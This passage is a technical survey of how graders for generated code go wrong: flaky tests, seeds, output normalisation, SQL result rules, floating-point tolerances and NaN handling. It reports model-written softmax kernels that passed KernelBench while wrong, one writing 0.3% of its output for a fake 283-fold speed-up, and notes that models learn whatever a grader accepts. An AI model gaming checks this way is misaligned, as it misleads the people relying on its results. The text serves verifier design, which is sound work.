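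### What chance failures cost

As with wrong expected outputs, a small failure rate per test becomes a large one per program. Suppose a suite has 50 tests, and each fails a correct program by chance 0.2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the suite rejects a correct program with probability

$$1 - 0.998^{50} \approx 0.095.$$

If a model writes eight correct programs for this task, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them gets no reward.

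Rerunning each failed test, and counting it as failed only if it fails again, would cut the 9.5% to about 0.02%. But a retry also helps wrong programs pass. If a threading bug makes a program fail one test half the time, the retry raises its chance of passing from 50% to 75%.

Measured rates of variation between runs differ widely for software tasks. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, three times each. Only two evaluations gave mixed results, both on the same task out of 200. The count did not rise when they cut the computing power from four processors to a quarter of one.

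Changes in the test conditions mattered more than chance. In 23 evaluations, every rerun on the original machine gave a different verdict from the archived one. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, and the reruns had no network access. Seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The other seven had no known cause, and reruns on a second machine matched the archived verdicts.

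### Comparing the reference with itself

A grader can measure how much a task's output varies by running the reference several times and comparing the results. If those results differ, a mismatch between the reference's output and a generated program's is weak evidence of a bug.

Before training a software-engineering agent, Li, Wang and colleagues (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026) ran each task's reference patch three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and shuffled test order. They kept a task only if every test gave the same result each time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in SWE-Gym and 9.4% in SWE-rebench, two collections of training tasks. Most of the 166 tasks removed from SWE-Gym had tests that depended on set order, hash randomisation or time zones.

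These rates are much higher than the one task in 200 that Ding and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues changed the seeds and the test order on purpose, which exposes hidden dependence on both. Another may be that SWE-bench Verified had already gone through human review.

Three runs catch frequent failures but miss most rare ones. The suite of 50 tests, each failing 0.2% of the time, passes three runs in a row with probability $0.998^{150} \approx 0.74$. According to *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), 500 runs give a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one failure from a test that fails 1% of the time. For a test that fails 0.2% of the time, the chance is only 63%.

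More runs on one machine may not reveal variation that depends on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that an earlier study had found flaky and reran them on different hardware. Only 62 varied, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. Self-comparison therefore needs to happen on the grading machines.

Some pipelines run the reference repeatedly for the opposite purpose. Ding and colleagues mention one that retries a failed reference patch up to ten times. If a single pass is enough to keep the task, the pipeline will admit tasks whose reference fails half the time, and a correct generated program that gets only one attempt will have the same chance of failing.

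Comparing two runs of the reference also helps when only part of the output varies. If both runs print the same log line except for the time of day, the grader can ignore the time and compare the rest. It should ignore only the time, because a grader that skips the whole line would miss other errors in it, such as a wrong count of saved records.

A generated program's output can vary between runs even when the reference's output does not. A reviewer then has to check whether the task allows every output the program produces. If it does, the comparator is too strict; otherwise the program is wrong, even if it passes on some runs.

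### Fixing seeds and surroundings

Many random-number generators compute their whole sequence from a starting value, the seed. A grader that sets the same seed before each run gets the same numbers each time. This works well when the random numbers are part of the input, such as test data or the starting weights of a neural network, provided the grader sets the seed at the right moment.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) made this mistake in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* when checking three GPU kernels for convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring values using a set of weights. Their grader drew random weights for the reference and then for the generated version without resetting the seed in between, so the two had different weights. The kernels appeared to have errors of 140%, although they were correct to within the rounding of the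 16-bit number format.

An error of about 140% is what unrelated outputs would produce. Let $y$ be the reference's output and $\hat{y}$ the kernel's, and measure the error by the length of their difference relative to the length of $y$. If the two outputs are independent, average zero and have the same typical size, then

$$E\|\hat{y}-y\|^2 = E\|\hat{y}\|^2 + E\|y\|^2 = 2E\|y\|^2,$$

so the relative error is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 141%. Resetting the seed immediately before building each version gave both the same weights.

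Running the reference in place of the generated program would have exposed the fault, because the check would have shown a 140% error between the reference and its own output. Agarwal and colleagues used a similar control. They ran a hand-written kernel that they knew to be correct through the whole grading process, which revealed four of the ten measurement errors they found.

Fixing a seed can also hide a bug, such as the unsorted set that ChatGPT's program returns for HumanEval problem 58. If the input lists hold words, a fixed hash seed gives the same verdict on every run, but that verdict may be a pass. Running the program under several hash seeds and requiring it to pass every time is better. If two words appear in both lists and come out in either order equally often, the program passes one run with probability 1/2 but all five of five runs with probability 1/32.

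The network needs similar treatment. Li and colleagues install packages from a local mirror with fixed versions. They record the responses to any web requests the tests make while the reference runs, then replay them during training. A correct program may make a request that the reference never made, so they treat an unmatched request as a fault in the task and exclude the task.

A grader that stores only the packages used by the reference solution can reject correct programs. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a grader for 11 Go programming tasks, and the reference patches all passed. But of 15 other patches that had passed the official tests, 6 failed because they needed a different package or version. All 6 passed once the researchers supplied what was missing. The researchers chose tasks where this was likely to happen, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

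### Outputs that should be random

A fixed seed doesn't help if the task asks for a random output. Two correct programs that shuffle a deck of cards by different methods will produce different orders even with the same seed. The grader has to run the program many times and test whether the outputs have the right distribution.

Take a function that should simulate a fair die. In 6,000 rolls, each face should appear about 1,000 times. The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts $O_i$ are from the expected count $E_i$:

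$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

The chi-squared statistic for a fair die exceeds 20.5 in only about 1 in 1,000 tests, so the grader can reject any program that scores higher. A program whose 6,000 simulated rolls produce counts of 1,012, 985, 1,030, 968, 1,003 and 1,002 for the six faces scores 2.3 and passes.

A programmer might simulate a die by taking a random number between 0 and 5, rounding it to the nearest whole number and adding 1. Only numbers below 0.5 produce a 1 and only those above 4.5 produce a 6, so these faces appear half as often as the others. The expected counts are 600, 1,200, 1,200, 1,200, 1,200 and 600, which give a statistic of 480. The test will reject this program almost every time.

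Smaller errors take more rolls to detect. If a die shows a 6 on 17.5% of rolls instead of 16.7%, the statistic averages about 8 over 6,000 rolls, and the die will nearly always pass. Over 600,000 rolls the statistic averages about 305, and the die will fail. The test also ignores the order of the rolls, so a program that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 over and over passes with a statistic of 0. A second test on pairs of consecutive rolls would catch that.

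A statistical test occasionally rejects a correct program by chance. A suite of 50 such tests would do so 4.9% of the time, so a grader that uses many of them needs a higher threshold for each.

The right distribution is harder to state when a program calls a language model. Some databases now accept queries that ask a model to judge each row, for example by deciding whether a review is positive. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested graders on such queries in two database systems. Comparing a query's results with those of a reference query recognised only 36% of the correct queries on one system and 25% on the other.

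A language model that read both queries and their results recognised 84% and 92% of the correct ones, but it also accepted 18% and 33% of the wrong ones. The percentages imply samples of only about 36 and 15 queries, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap in recognising correct queries is still large.

### Canonical forms

Even when both programs are repeatable, they may write the same answer differently. A grader can deal with this by converting both outputs to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing all outputs that mean the same. Formally, it is a map $k$ such that

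$$k(a) = k(b) \quad \text{if and only if } a \text{ and } b \text{ mean the same.}$$

The grader then compares $k(a)$ and $k(b)$ exactly. It will reject correct programs if $k$ gives different forms to outputs that mean the same thing, and accept wrong programs if $k$ gives the same form to outputs that mean different things.

Suppose the reference prints `{"id": 7, "total": 0.5}` and a generated program prints `{"total":0.50,"id":7}`. Both outputs represent the same record in JSON, a common text format for data, but they differ in spacing, key order and number format. Comparing them as text would reject the program, but reading both as JSON and comparing the data would accept it.

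*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same fault in rewards for mathematics, where a text comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A model trained on such a reward learns which notation the grader accepts, which is not a mathematical skill. If the notation matters, the task description should specify it.

Too much normalisation is harder to notice than too little because it lets wrong programs pass. In problem 58, which asks for sorted output, a comparator that sorts both outputs turns ChatGPT's [8, 1, 6] into the correct [1, 6, 8] and accepts the program. The same comparator would suit a task that allows any order, so the output's type alone isn't enough to choose $k$.

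Comparison rules that look equivalent can also give different results. Notes on automatic marking from the University of Waterloo suggest several ways to ignore order in a student's list, including sorting both lists and checking that every element of each list appears in the other. Sorting keeps [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3] distinct, but the second method treats them as equal because it ignores how often an element occurs.

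Comparators for large datasets often use one loose rule for every problem, because writing a separate rule for each would take too long. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) used a comparator that ignored differences in case and whitespace and allowed small numerical differences. The paper reports a check for wrong programs that had passed for this reason, which found none in its sample of contest problems. But if the task is to convert text to capitals, a comparator that ignores case accepts a program that returns the text unchanged. A comparator that turns every string of digits into a number accepts a program that shortens the American postcode 02139 to 2139.

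Choosing the rule separately for each problem avoids these faults. In *HARDTESTGEN*, 25.4% of the problems needed a comparison function of their own.

Some comparisons have no canonical form. Suppose two numbers count as equal if they differ by at most 0.01. Then 1.000 equals 1.008, and 1.008 equals 1.016, so $k$ would have to give all three the same value. But 1.000 and 1.016 differ by more than 0.01, so $k$ would also have to give them different values.

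### Grading the results of database queries

Models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries, are usually rewarded when their query returns the same rows as a reference query. Whether the order of the rows or the number of duplicates matters depends on the question.

The BIRD benchmark compares query results as sets, ignoring both order and repeats. The Spider benchmark compares them as multisets, which ignore order but count repeats. Suppose a shop received payments of 50, 50 and 20, and the question asks for the amount of every payment. A query that removes duplicates returns 50 and 20. Comparing the results as sets marks this query correct, although the amounts it returns add up to 70 instead of 120.

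*ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) regraded published answers to 1,532 BIRD questions. When grading counted repeated rows, scores fell by 5.81 to 6.79 percentage points for three models in the same system, and by 5.22 and 3.39 points for two other systems.

Some of these lost points don't reflect real errors. If the question is which cities have customers, a list that includes Paris twice still answers it, but multiset grading rejects the list if the reference includes Paris only once. The reference query may also be the one with the wrong repeats. An expert audit of BIRD's training data found mistakes in about half of the reference queries. Zhou and Lin offer the multiset score as an additional measurement, not a replacement for BIRD's rule.

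Set grading is still used in training. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) awards 2.0 of a possible 3.8 reward points for a match under BIRD's rule. This reward does not penalize a model for repeating rows that it should have merged.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) labels each question with the grading rule that suits it. The default is set grading, and there are two alternatives. List grading compares the results cell by cell and is used for questions that ask for rows in a certain order. Subset grading is used for questions such as "name any two papers by this author". The reference query returns all the author's papers, and the grader checks that the generated query returned the right number of rows and that they are all in the reference result.

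| Rule | Question it suits | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Which cities have customers? | Accepts the wrong order for "the top five products, best first" and missing repeats for "the amount of every payment" |
| Multiset | What was the amount of every payment? | Accepts the wrong order for the top five and rejects harmless repeats in the list of cities |
| List | What are the top five products, best first? | Rejects the right cities or payments in another order |
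| Subset | Name any two papers by this author. | Accepts any two papers for "the author's two most cited papers" |

Set, multiset and list grading all fail on the "any two" question because they reject a correct pair of papers if the reference returned a different pair. Under subset grading, a query can pass by returning the same paper twice if the grader counts rows without checking that they differ.

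Ties cause trouble even under the right grading rule. If two products in a top-five list tie for third place, either can be listed before the other, but list grading accepts only the reference's order. If two tie for fifth place, the reference arbitrarily drops one. For questions about a single extreme, such as the film with the most ratings, Zhu and colleagues rewrote reference queries to return every tied row. For a top-five list, either the question needs to state a tie-breaking rule or the checker needs to accept tied items in any order.

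*UniQL* (2026) partly automates the choice of how to compare query results. It compares row order if the reference query specifies one, and otherwise ignores order but counts repeated rows. This needs no labels, but if a reference query sorts its rows for no reason, the check requires that order even though it isn't part of the question.

Column names and positions raise the same issue. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a correct query that fails the check because it names a column "OrderCount" instead of "TotalOrders". A checker can avoid this by ignoring column names, but if it also ignores column order, it could pass a query that swaps the home and away scores of a football match.

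### Which outputs the grader observes

A comparator can find differences only in what the grader records. Most graders record either the value that a function returns or the text that a program prints, but programs have other effects:

- Exit code: the search tool grep ends with code 0 if it finds a match and 1 if it doesn't, and other scripts rely on this. A version that prints the right lines but always ends with 0 passes a comparison of printed text.
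- Files: a program should save a table and print "done". If the grader reads only the printed text, a program that prints "done" and saves nothing passes.
- Changed arguments: a function for problem 58 can return the right list but also sort one of the input lists in place, which changes data that the caller may still need.

Leaving an effect out has the same result as too much normalisation, because it merges runs that differ only in that effect.

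Changed arguments can also make the comparison fail when the generated code is correct. Suppose the generated function returns the right result but empties its first list, and the grader then passes the same list to the reference. The reference gets an empty list and returns an empty result, so the outputs differ. Giving each program its own copy of the input prevents this, and comparing each copy with the original afterwards shows whether either program changed its arguments.

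Researchers who check rewritten code tend to define its behaviour broadly. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) treats two versions of a program as equivalent if the same calling code gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible state changes from both. *MatchFixAgent* (2025), a tool for validating translated code, also checks file operations, network calls and changes to global variables.

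Comparing more effects catches more bugs but also picks up more accidental differences, such as the wording of an error message, the name of a temporary file or the time in a log. The grader has to decide whether the task requires each effect and how to compare it. For translations from C to Rust, comparing return values alone is rarely enough, since many C functions write their result to memory that the caller supplies and return only a status code.

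## Floating-point tolerances

Rounded numbers have no useful canonical form, so a comparator has to allow a small difference, called the tolerance. For some numerical tasks, no single tolerance avoids both false rejections and false acceptances.

### Why correct programs disagree

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24, or about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

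$$(100000000 + 1) - 100000000 = 0, \qquad (100000000 - 100000000) + 1 = 1.$$

A GPU adds up a long list by giving each of many threads a part of it and then combining their partial sums. Programmers can divide the list in many ways, which changes the order of addition. Floating-point addition rounds at each step, so the order can affect the result, and two correct kernels often differ in their last digits.

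Deep learning often uses formats shorter than 32 bits, such as FP16, which has 11 significant bits, and BF16, which has only 8. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are therefore 0.0078 apart. Well-written kernels read and write these formats but keep their running totals in 32 bits. If a kernel keeps its total in BF16 and adds 1 to it 4,096 times, the total stops increasing at 256, because 257 needs nine bits and rounds back to 256. A good tolerance allows for a different order of addition but still catches a mistake like this.

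### The usual formula and how it fails

Graders of numerical code usually accept a value $a$ from the generated program if

$$|a-b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |b|,$$

where $b$ is the reference's value in the same position. The absolute tolerance, atol, allows the same difference everywhere and matters most where $b$ is near 0. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows a difference in proportion to $b$. If both are 0.01, the program can be off by 10.01 where the reference is 1,000, but by only 0.01 where it is 0. The whole output passes only if every value does. KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and to 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

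The absolute term lets a table of zeros pass if the correct values are small enough. With $a = 0$, the condition becomes $|b| \le \text{atol}/(1-\text{rtol})$, and this limit is about 0.0101 at KernelBench's 16-bit setting. One KernelBench task is softmax, which turns each row of a table into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than the limit, and a program that returns only zeros passes.

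The relative term is too generous with large whole numbers, which need exact comparison. If rtol is 0.0001, an answer that is off by one passes whenever $1 \le 0.0001 \times |b|$, which is true from 10,000 upward. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found this in a checker for maths answers. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted the rest, which were 16% of the 1,287 it judged. Three other checkers rejected them all. In a code grader, the same setting would accept an error of 362 from a program that should count the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten jobs.

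Using rtol without atol makes correct values near zero fail. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$, and 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2 gives about $2.8 \times 10^{-17}$. The exact answer is 0, so both results are off only by rounding error. But the first is twice the second, so when checked against the second it fails any relative tolerance below 100%. An absolute tolerance of $10^{-12}$ would accept it.

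A correct kernel can fail an rtol check because the rounding error of a sum depends on the size of the numbers being added, while the error rtol allows depends only on the size of the result. When positive and negative terms cancel, the result can be far smaller than the terms. Shi (2026) points out in *Beyond atol and rtol* that the relative error of a correct kernel therefore has no upper limit. Shi also found that correct versions of one normalisation kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on rows of numbers close to zero.

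The right tolerance also depends on the size of the inputs. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that multiplied 1,024 by 1,024 matrices in BF16. The largest error was below 0.0001 when the inputs were typically around 0.01, and between 1,000 and 2,000 when they ranged from −100 to 100. An absolute tolerance that suits the large inputs would accept almost any output for the small ones.

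### Two wrong softmax kernels

Agarwal and colleagues checked 60 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and found that an output of all zeros passes 4 of them at the 16-bit tolerance. It also passes 2 of those 4, including softmax, at the 32-bit tolerance.

Two incorrect model-written kernels passed the check on the softmax task. One split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Each chunk summed to 1, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The average output was about 0.001, which is 384 times too large, but the error was well within the tolerance of 0.01. The 32-bit tolerance would have rejected this kernel but still accepted a table of zeros. KernelBench scored the kernel as correct and 1.74 times as fast as the baseline, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result.

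The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speed-up. The researchers investigated because softmax spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so no kernel can speed it up that much. The kernel's rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1, so the unwritten part must have been close to zero rather than the reference's result left in recycled memory. Neither kernel triggered KernelBench's check for cheating, which looks for forbidden library calls.

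Such a kernel can earn more than an honest one even if the reward has an upper limit. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, give a reward of 0 to a kernel with incorrect output. A kernel that passes and runs $s$ times as fast as the compiler's version earns

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}.$$

A correct kernel that only matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, while a wrong one that passes with a measured speed-up of 283 scores almost exactly 1. Tehrani and colleagues also analyse the code and use a language model to look for cheating, so they do not rely on the tolerance alone.

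### Checks that ignore scale

Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that work the same way for large and small outputs. If $y$ is the reference's output and $\hat{y}$ the kernel's, they require

$$\frac{\|\hat{y}-y\|}{\|y\|} < 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\max|\hat{y}-y|}{\max|y|} < 0.05,$$

where $\|y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all values in $y$. They also compare the share of the output that the kernel filled with the share of nonzero values in the reference's output. Where the operation has a known property, such as softmax rows adding up to 1, they test that too.

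For a table of zeros, both ratios are exactly 1, however small the right values are. For the kernel whose rows added up to 384, both are in the hundreds. It helps to have both ratios because, if a softmax kernel left one of 4,096 rows empty, the first would be only about $\sqrt{1/4096} \approx 0.016$ and would pass, but the second would be close to 1.

Agarwal and colleagues say that the error ratios, the filled share and the known properties would each have caught both wrong kernels. The filled share could not have caught both, because a row adds up to 384 only if the kernel has filled all 384 chunks.

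The ratios can also miss large errors in small values, because they measure every error against the largest values in the output. If the reference returns 1,000 and 1, a kernel that returns 1,000 and 15 passes both checks with a ratio of 0.014. Measuring each error against its own reference value brings back the problem near zero. The researchers had tried something similar earlier, with a minimum divisor of $10^{-12}$, and three correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of $10^{11}$. A check would report that figure if the reference value was 0 and the difference of 0.1 was divided by the minimum.

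### Fixed tolerances in practice

Most developers choose a tolerance by hand. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), benchmark tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the kernels' actual errors.

Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in the Liger library has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. In vLLM, software for running language models, one test set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5. It missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory when a sequence started partway through a chunk of data. The loose tolerances contributed, but the test also compared only a small part of the output.

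### Calibrating on correct runs

Another approach is to set the tolerance from the measured errors of kernels known to be correct. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) ran such kernels on many inputs and recorded the largest error in each run. For each operation and number format, Sarkar set atol to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. For attention in FP16, this reduced atol from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184.

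Sarkar tested the new tolerances on seven deliberately faulty kernels. The new tolerances caught 2,034 of 2,467 faulty runs (82.4%), up from 1,805 (73.2%) with the old ones. The biggest gains were on softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. For one of these in FP16, detection rose from 28% to 66%. But 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels failed under the new tolerances, compared with none under the old ones.

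Correct kernels fail the tolerance check on about 1% of runs. A grader that requires a kernel to pass on five inputs would therefore reject about 5% of correct kernels, if the failures were independent. The true rate may be higher, because Sarkar calibrated the tolerances on the same runs used to test them.

Shi's results suggest that the false rejection rate can be much higher. Shi set tolerances by the same rule and applied them to later runs of correct kernels from three libraries. The tolerances rejected 31% to 41% of those runs, and at least 90% on rows chosen to magnify rounding errors. A calibrated tolerance is reliable only for inputs like those in the calibration runs, and a training set with many tasks and input sizes will include many that differ from them.

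### Deriving the tolerance from error growth

Theory can supply a tolerance without any record of correct runs. Each addition makes a small rounding error that may be positive or negative. Over $N$ additions these errors partly cancel, so their total tends to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ rather than $N$. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, set

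$$\text{atol} \approx 4\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N} \times \text{scale}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, and the scale is the typical size of the values. For a 32-bit sum of 4,096 terms with a scale of 1, $\varepsilon$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and the tolerance is about 0.00003. In Shah and Shrestha's calibration test, a correct kernel's error was 1/110 of a threshold of this size, and a faulty kernel's error was 76 times the threshold.

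Measurements by Yoo and colleagues fit the formula. They multiplied square matrices of random numbers in 32-bit arithmetic. When the matrix size $N$ rose 16-fold, from 256 to 4,096, the average error rose 15-fold. The formula predicts a 16-fold rise, because the values in the product grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ and the formula multiplies their size by another $\sqrt{N}$.

Rounding errors do not always cancel. Shi gives the example of a table of identical values, where the same error can repeat at every step. A correct kernel's total error could then exceed a tolerance based on $\sqrt{N}$.

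Shi derives a separate tolerance for every value in the output. The tester writes the reference as a short program that specifies where a correct kernel rounds and to which format. A tool called numoracle then tracks the possible error through each step. On each of two GPUs, it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. It also caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83.

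Shi tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances for the Liger kernels. Of those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs, none caught more than 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50.

The drawback is that someone has to specify the rounding steps, which determine which kernels count as correct. A generated kernel that rounds once more than the specification allows may fail, even if the loss of accuracy would not matter. The task description therefore needs to specify which steps may use short formats. For some extreme inputs, numoracle also returns "inconclusive", and a training system needs a rule for that case.

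### Checking each step

An error in one step may not show in the final output, because later steps can shrink it or mask it with rounding. Yoo and colleagues planted six bugs in a BF16 block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They compared fixed tolerances on the final output with a separate tolerance for each step. They set each step's tolerance to the largest error in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. The table shows how many of 20 runs each method rejected.

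| Version of the block | Final output, atol 0.01 | Final output, atol 0.1 | Each step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not subtract the mean when normalising | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Approximates the activation function | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Leaves out the end of a weight matrix | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps a running total in BF16 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not add the input back at the end | 20 | 20 | 20 |
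| Uses the wrong activation function | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The tolerance of 0.01 is useless because it rejects every correct run, and 0.1 misses two of the bugs completely. For the approximate activation function, no tolerance on the final output would have worked, since the error of the faulty version was sometimes smaller than that of the correct one. Immediately after the activation function, the faulty version's error was always larger. (Whether the approximation is a bug at all depends on whether the task asks for the exact function.)

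In 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are much smaller, a fixed tolerance on the final output caught all six bugs. Checking each step caught no more bugs and rejected one correct run in 20.

Step-by-step checking requires a kernel that exposes its intermediate results. MKEvolve can provide these results because it builds its kernels from separate parts. But many fast kernels combine several steps to avoid writing intermediate results to memory, and a grader that requires those results rules out this optimisation.

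### NaN and infinity

A result too large for the format becomes infinity, and an undefined operation such as 0/0 gives NaN, short for "not a number". Testing whether NaN is less than, equal to or greater than any value always gives false. A comparator that accepts a value if $|a-b| \le$ the tolerance therefore rejects NaN, even where the reference also returns NaN. A seemingly equivalent comparator that rejects a value if $|a-b| >$ the tolerance accepts a kernel that returns NaN everywhere. Graders need a separate rule for infinity and NaN.

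Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 kernels from the training data of DR. KERNEL, all of which that project's own pipeline had accepted. They found that 1,043 of them, or 39.5%, failed at least one test that needs no tolerance. Some kernels failed in more than one way:

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Lost or misplaced a NaN or infinity | 868 |
| Gave different outputs in five identical runs | 126 |
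| Did not run | 62 |
| Returned the same block of memory from separate calls | 25 |
| Caused a GPU error | 16 |

Without the test for NaN and infinity, only 229 kernels (8.7%) fail. So the failure rate depends mostly on whether a kernel has to handle these values as the reference does.

Shah and Shrestha argue that a kernel should pass on a NaN whenever the PyTorch module it is meant to replace does, because returning an ordinary number instead would change the module's behaviour. NaNs also help reveal bugs. Shah and Shrestha's own kernels produced NaNs by mistake twice during development, once because an exponential became too large, and they noticed because the NaNs spread to the output. A kernel that turned them into ordinary numbers would have let training continue on corrupted data.

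On the other hand, the test puts NaNs and infinities into the input, and nothing in a task that supplies only finite random inputs indicates that the code must handle them. For such a task, they may count as forbidden inputs. Shah and Shrestha accept that some authors may never have meant to support them. Code can also easily lose a NaN by accident. On many GPUs, the standard instruction for the larger of two numbers ignores a NaN and returns the other number, so a ReLU kernel that uses it turns NaN into 0, even though it is correct on every finite input.

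Shah and Shrestha make a similar allowance. They exclude the treatment of extremely small numbers from the 39.5% because many kernels round these numbers to zero on purpose. Including it would raise the figure to 43.7%.

It makes sense to separate NaNs in the input from those that arise during the calculation. If a permitted, finite input correctly produces infinity or NaN, the kernel should return that result. But a kernel should have to handle NaNs in its input only if the prompt requires it, which takes one sentence to specify. For tasks without that requirement, 8.7% is the fairer figure, though even that includes debatable cases. Some of the 62 kernels that did not run may have failed because of the software tools around them. A kernel whose threads add numbers in a varying order also fails the test that repeated runs give identical results, even if every result is accurate.

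The audit also included tests that do use a tolerance, for example on new input sizes. When these are counted, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one test, or 42.9% without the test for NaN and infinity. KernelBench's original check, with both tolerances at 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that failed the audit and rejected only 14 that passed it. Tightening the 32-bit tolerance to 0.0001 only reduced the 1,487 to 1,263, so most of the disagreement comes from things the usual check doesn't test.

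### References that are less accurate than the kernel

A tolerance around the reference's value makes sense only if that value is accurate. If the reference uses a low-precision format, the generated kernel may be more accurate than the reference. In an example from Shi, the exact value is about 0.00146491. A Liger kernel returns 0.00146484, but the BF16 reference in PyTorch returns 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerances for BF16 allow a difference of about 0.00004 here. The actual difference is 0.00035, so the Liger kernel fails the check.

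In Shi's tests, the default tolerances rejected 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels and every run of correct vLLM kernels. A reward based on this comparison would favour kernels that repeat the reference's rounding errors.

Computing the reference in 64-bit arithmetic, as both Shi and Sarkar do, solves this problem when the goal is accuracy, but sometimes the goal is to match an existing program. One Liger kernel was more accurate than the version in Hugging Face, a widely used model library, and the Liger developers changed their kernel to round an intermediate result where Hugging Face does. Both versions of the Liger kernel pass against an accurate reference, so the comparison cannot show whether the change was made correctly. The task description needs to state whether the code should be accurate or match an existing program.

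### Judging by the effect on the whole model

A grader can also test whether a kernel's error makes the language model that uses it less accurate. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this by putting generated kernels into the frameworks they were written for. Its 31 tasks came from real changes to PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, another system for running language models. On average across the five models that wrote the kernels, only 47.65% of the kernels that had passed all their unit tests preserved the accuracy of the language model running on them.

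One of these kernels split a long sum between threads that finished in a varying order, and rounded partial results to a different format than the developers' version did. Each call deviated only slightly, and the kernel passed its unit tests. But the deviations built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words, and the language model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

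Huang and colleagues argue that no tolerance set for the kernel alone could have been right. The acceptable error depends on how many layers call the kernel, how long the model's answers are and which number formats the rest of the model uses. A kernel accurate enough for one model might be too inaccurate for another.

The 47.65% figure is rough because the published percentages imply only about ten kernels per model. Besides rounding, it also reflects ordinary bugs, such as missing boundary checks, that better unit tests could have caught.

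Testing the whole model does not remove the need for a tolerance either. Benchmark scores vary by chance, and if a kernel's rounding is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a rule of "no worse than before" will reject the kernel about half the time. A whole-model test can also miss a serious bug. The vLLM fault appeared only when a sequence started partway through a chunk, so a benchmark without such sequences would have missed it.

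Running a language model through a benchmark for every verdict would also be too slow for most reinforcement learning, which needs many thousands of verdicts. It is more practical as a final check on kernels that have already passed a faster test.

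## What equivalence with a source program means

In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach (2026) asks what "equivalent" means if the code is the specification. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA to automate translation from C to Rust. He doubts that translation removes the problem of a wrong reference as simply as it seems to. The task is to write a Rust program that does what an existing C program does, so the C program's output seems right by definition. Independence also seems not to matter, because the translation is supposed to share the C program's behaviour, including its mistakes.

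Differential checking still depends on its other assumptions. C code seldom specifies which inputs it must handle. The C language allows several outputs for some inputs, and some programs give different outputs on different runs. Somebody also has to choose a comparator. Even the reference is right only if the C program has a defined output for the input and its owner wants to keep that output.

### What the C standard leaves open

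The C standard does not fix the result of every operation. It leaves the most freedom with undefined behaviour, where it places no requirement at all on what the program does. Overflow of a signed whole number is an example:

`int grows(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }`

The largest value of a 32-bit `int` is 2,147,483,647. If x has this value and the processor does the addition, the sum usually wraps around to −2,147,483,648 and the function returns 0. But a compiler may assume that signed numbers never overflow and replace the whole comparison with 1. It may also produce code that crashes. Code compiled with Clang typically returns 0 without optimisation and 1 with it.

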